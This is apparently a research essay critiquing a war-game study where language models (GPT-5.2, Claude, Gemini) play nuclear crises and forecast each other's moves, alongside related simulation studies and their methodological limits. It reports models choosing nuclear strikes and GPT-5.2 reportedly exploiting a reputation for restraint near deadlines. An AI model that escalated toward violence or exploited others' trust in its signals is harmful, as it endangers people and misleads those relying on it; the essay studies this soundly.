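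Because accidents could only make an action more aggressive, they may also have distorted the forecast errors. Two steps up the nuclear part of the scale typically add about 200 points. If Payne scored forecasts against the action after the accident, which the paper does not specify, the 46 accidents would have added about 14 points to the average error over some 650 forecasts (46 × 200 / 650). Some of GPT-5.2's apparent optimism would then be a failure to predict random events. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes a related objection to the mechanism. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament, and in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less aggressive action that an accident then escalated.

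### Projection

Payne also thinks GPT-5.2 projected its own way of thinking onto Claude. When Claude kept doing more than it had signaled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", suggesting that Claude either misjudged how others would see its choices or could not control its own escalation. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 valued consistency and so could not imagine a rival that broke its word on purpose.

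Twelve turns later in a game with the same kind of scenario, however, GPT-5.2 described Claude's escalation as deliberate, writing that Claude would use its discretion "to jump rungs when it suits them". Its earlier suggestion that Claude could not control its escalation was wrong as a general account, but it was almost the opposite of perceived centralization, because it explained a rival's aggression by a lack of control instead of a plan. It also shows that a model could at least suggest a cause other than intent.

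The overall figures partly support projection. GPT-5.2 was restrained and expected restraint, while Gemini was aggressive and expected aggression. But Claude was about as aggressive as Gemini, and its forecasts were not biased. Expectations may also influence behavior, because a model that expects an attack has a reason to act aggressively.

To test directly for projection, researchers could give GPT-5.2 exactly what Claude saw on a particular turn and ask what it would do. If GPT-5.2's forecasts of Claude's moves were consistently closer to its own choices in that position than to what Claude did, it would be projecting. A model that projects should also predict a copy of itself unusually well. Payne ran three games between copies of the same model but did not separately report the forecast errors from those games.

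### Rivals who changed when time ran out

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its rivals often failed to anticipate the change. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to an outright victory and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude expected GPT-5.2 to conduct a nuclear test as a show of strength, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. On the last turn of another game, Claude expected GPT-5.2 to repeat the conventional attack it had chosen for the previous five turns, but GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon.

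These look like cases of assimilation, since Claude fitted GPT-5.2's next move to an image formed from its earlier ones. The image was accurate for those turns. But both sides knew the deadline and the score, so Claude could have worked out that a rival about to lose would have little reason to hold back. Claude seems to have treated GPT-5.2's restraint as part of its character, when GPT-5.2 may have held back only because it still had time.

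Payne says that GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. In the game Payne describes at most length, GPT-5.2 did act with less force than it had signaled on turn 18. But on turn 19 it signaled a campaign of several nuclear strikes and chose exactly that, before an accident turned it into an all-out attack. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2, despite its reputation for optimism, wrote that Gemini would probably expand its own use of nuclear weapons and that it had to match this. It did not mention fooling anyone. Gemini, which usually expected the worst, had forecast a purely conventional effort from GPT-5.2 on that turn.

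In a different game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne concludes that Gemini recognized the danger but could not include it in its forecast. That may be right. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models formed inaccurate beliefs about hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's strategy, and often failed to act on the beliefs they had. But Payne's models had to name a single action, so Gemini may have taken the danger into account and still answered "threat". That would have been the correct answer if, for example, it judged a threat 40 percent likely and an all-out strike 30 percent likely. Asking for a probability for each action would have shown whether Gemini had accounted for the danger.

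All of these cases come from quotations Payne selected after seeing how the games ended. A fair test would count every turn when a losing side was near its deadline, including turns when it stayed calm and its rival correctly expected it to.

### Other simulations

Most other crisis simulations measure what models do, not what they believe about the other side. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and found that all the models escalated. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models in that study were more aggressive than the experts and could not account for meaningful differences between opponents, which would be a failure to understand the other side.

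Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Adding about 50 words of advice, including warnings that adversaries may feel threatened by offensive weapons and might misinterpret actions, lowered the average escalation score by only 8 percent. Asking the model to write down how it would avoid unwanted responses from adversaries lowered the score by 28 percent, and asking it for ways to de-escalate lowered it by 57 percent. Elbaum and Panter did not ask the model what it thought its rivals believed, so it is unclear whether writing about their responses helped it understand them better or whether it took the request as a hint to be careful.

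In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) recorded models' private reasons for going to war in a simpler game. Two models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and an attack by either ended the game. In 65 percent of games at least one attacked, often citing fear that the other would attack first. Both players were expansionists in the terms of Kydd's model, because each one's best outcome was to attack a rival that did nothing. Their fear of each other was therefore justified, unlike the fear in the spiral model.

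When the models could send public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell to 42.5 percent. Nearly all of the wars began in the first period, and players could not read a message until the second, so reassuring words cannot explain the drop. Being told that they could send messages must have made the models more peaceful. They may have expected a rival who could talk to be less dangerous, or the mention of messages may have made the game seem more cooperative.

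### Limits of the simulations

Payne's 650 or so forecasts come from only 21 games, and forecasts within a game depend on one another. A different run might also have produced different behavior. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which actions eight models, including GPT-5.2, recommended in nuclear scenarios. It did not measure beliefs about the other side, but each model answered every question five times, and on questions about escalation all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. A single statement from one turn is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually thinks.

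Payne also gave the models some of their beliefs about each other. His instructions described Beta's leader as unpredictable and dramatic, and told Alpha that this leader was "erratic", with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 later described Gemini in almost the same words, and Payne presents this as an assessment that emerged on its own. In one scenario the instructions said that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, so a model that feared an attack was only believing its instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This shows that the models differ, but the descriptions could still have affected how they saw their rivals.

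The models' training data included the theories that their behavior was supposed to confirm. Claude described one crisis as "a classic security dilemma spiral" and chose to de-escalate. In a game against a copy of itself, it warned of a dangerous spiral and then ordered several nuclear strikes. A model that can use Jervis's vocabulary may write what a strategist would be expected to write, so quotations that echo his work are weaker evidence for his theories than forecast errors in the direction he predicted.

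The rules of the game may explain some of the models' aggression, and so some of what they expected of each other. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a war game in which AI players found ways out of a nuclear crisis until one side received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. After that, the goal and the danger were both real. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they could not tell why their results differed from Payne's. Matlin's *Position* (2026) argues that open-ended war games should for now be used to find faults in models, and should not guide policy without an auditable case that they are safe.

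Researchers could learn more about misperception by restarting one of Payne's games just before a surprise and running the next turn a hundred times. They could remove the deadline in half the runs, or tell the forecaster that accidents happen to both sides. If Claude's forecast hardly changed without the deadline, Claude would be relying on its image of GPT-5.2 and overlooking GPT-5.2's situation.
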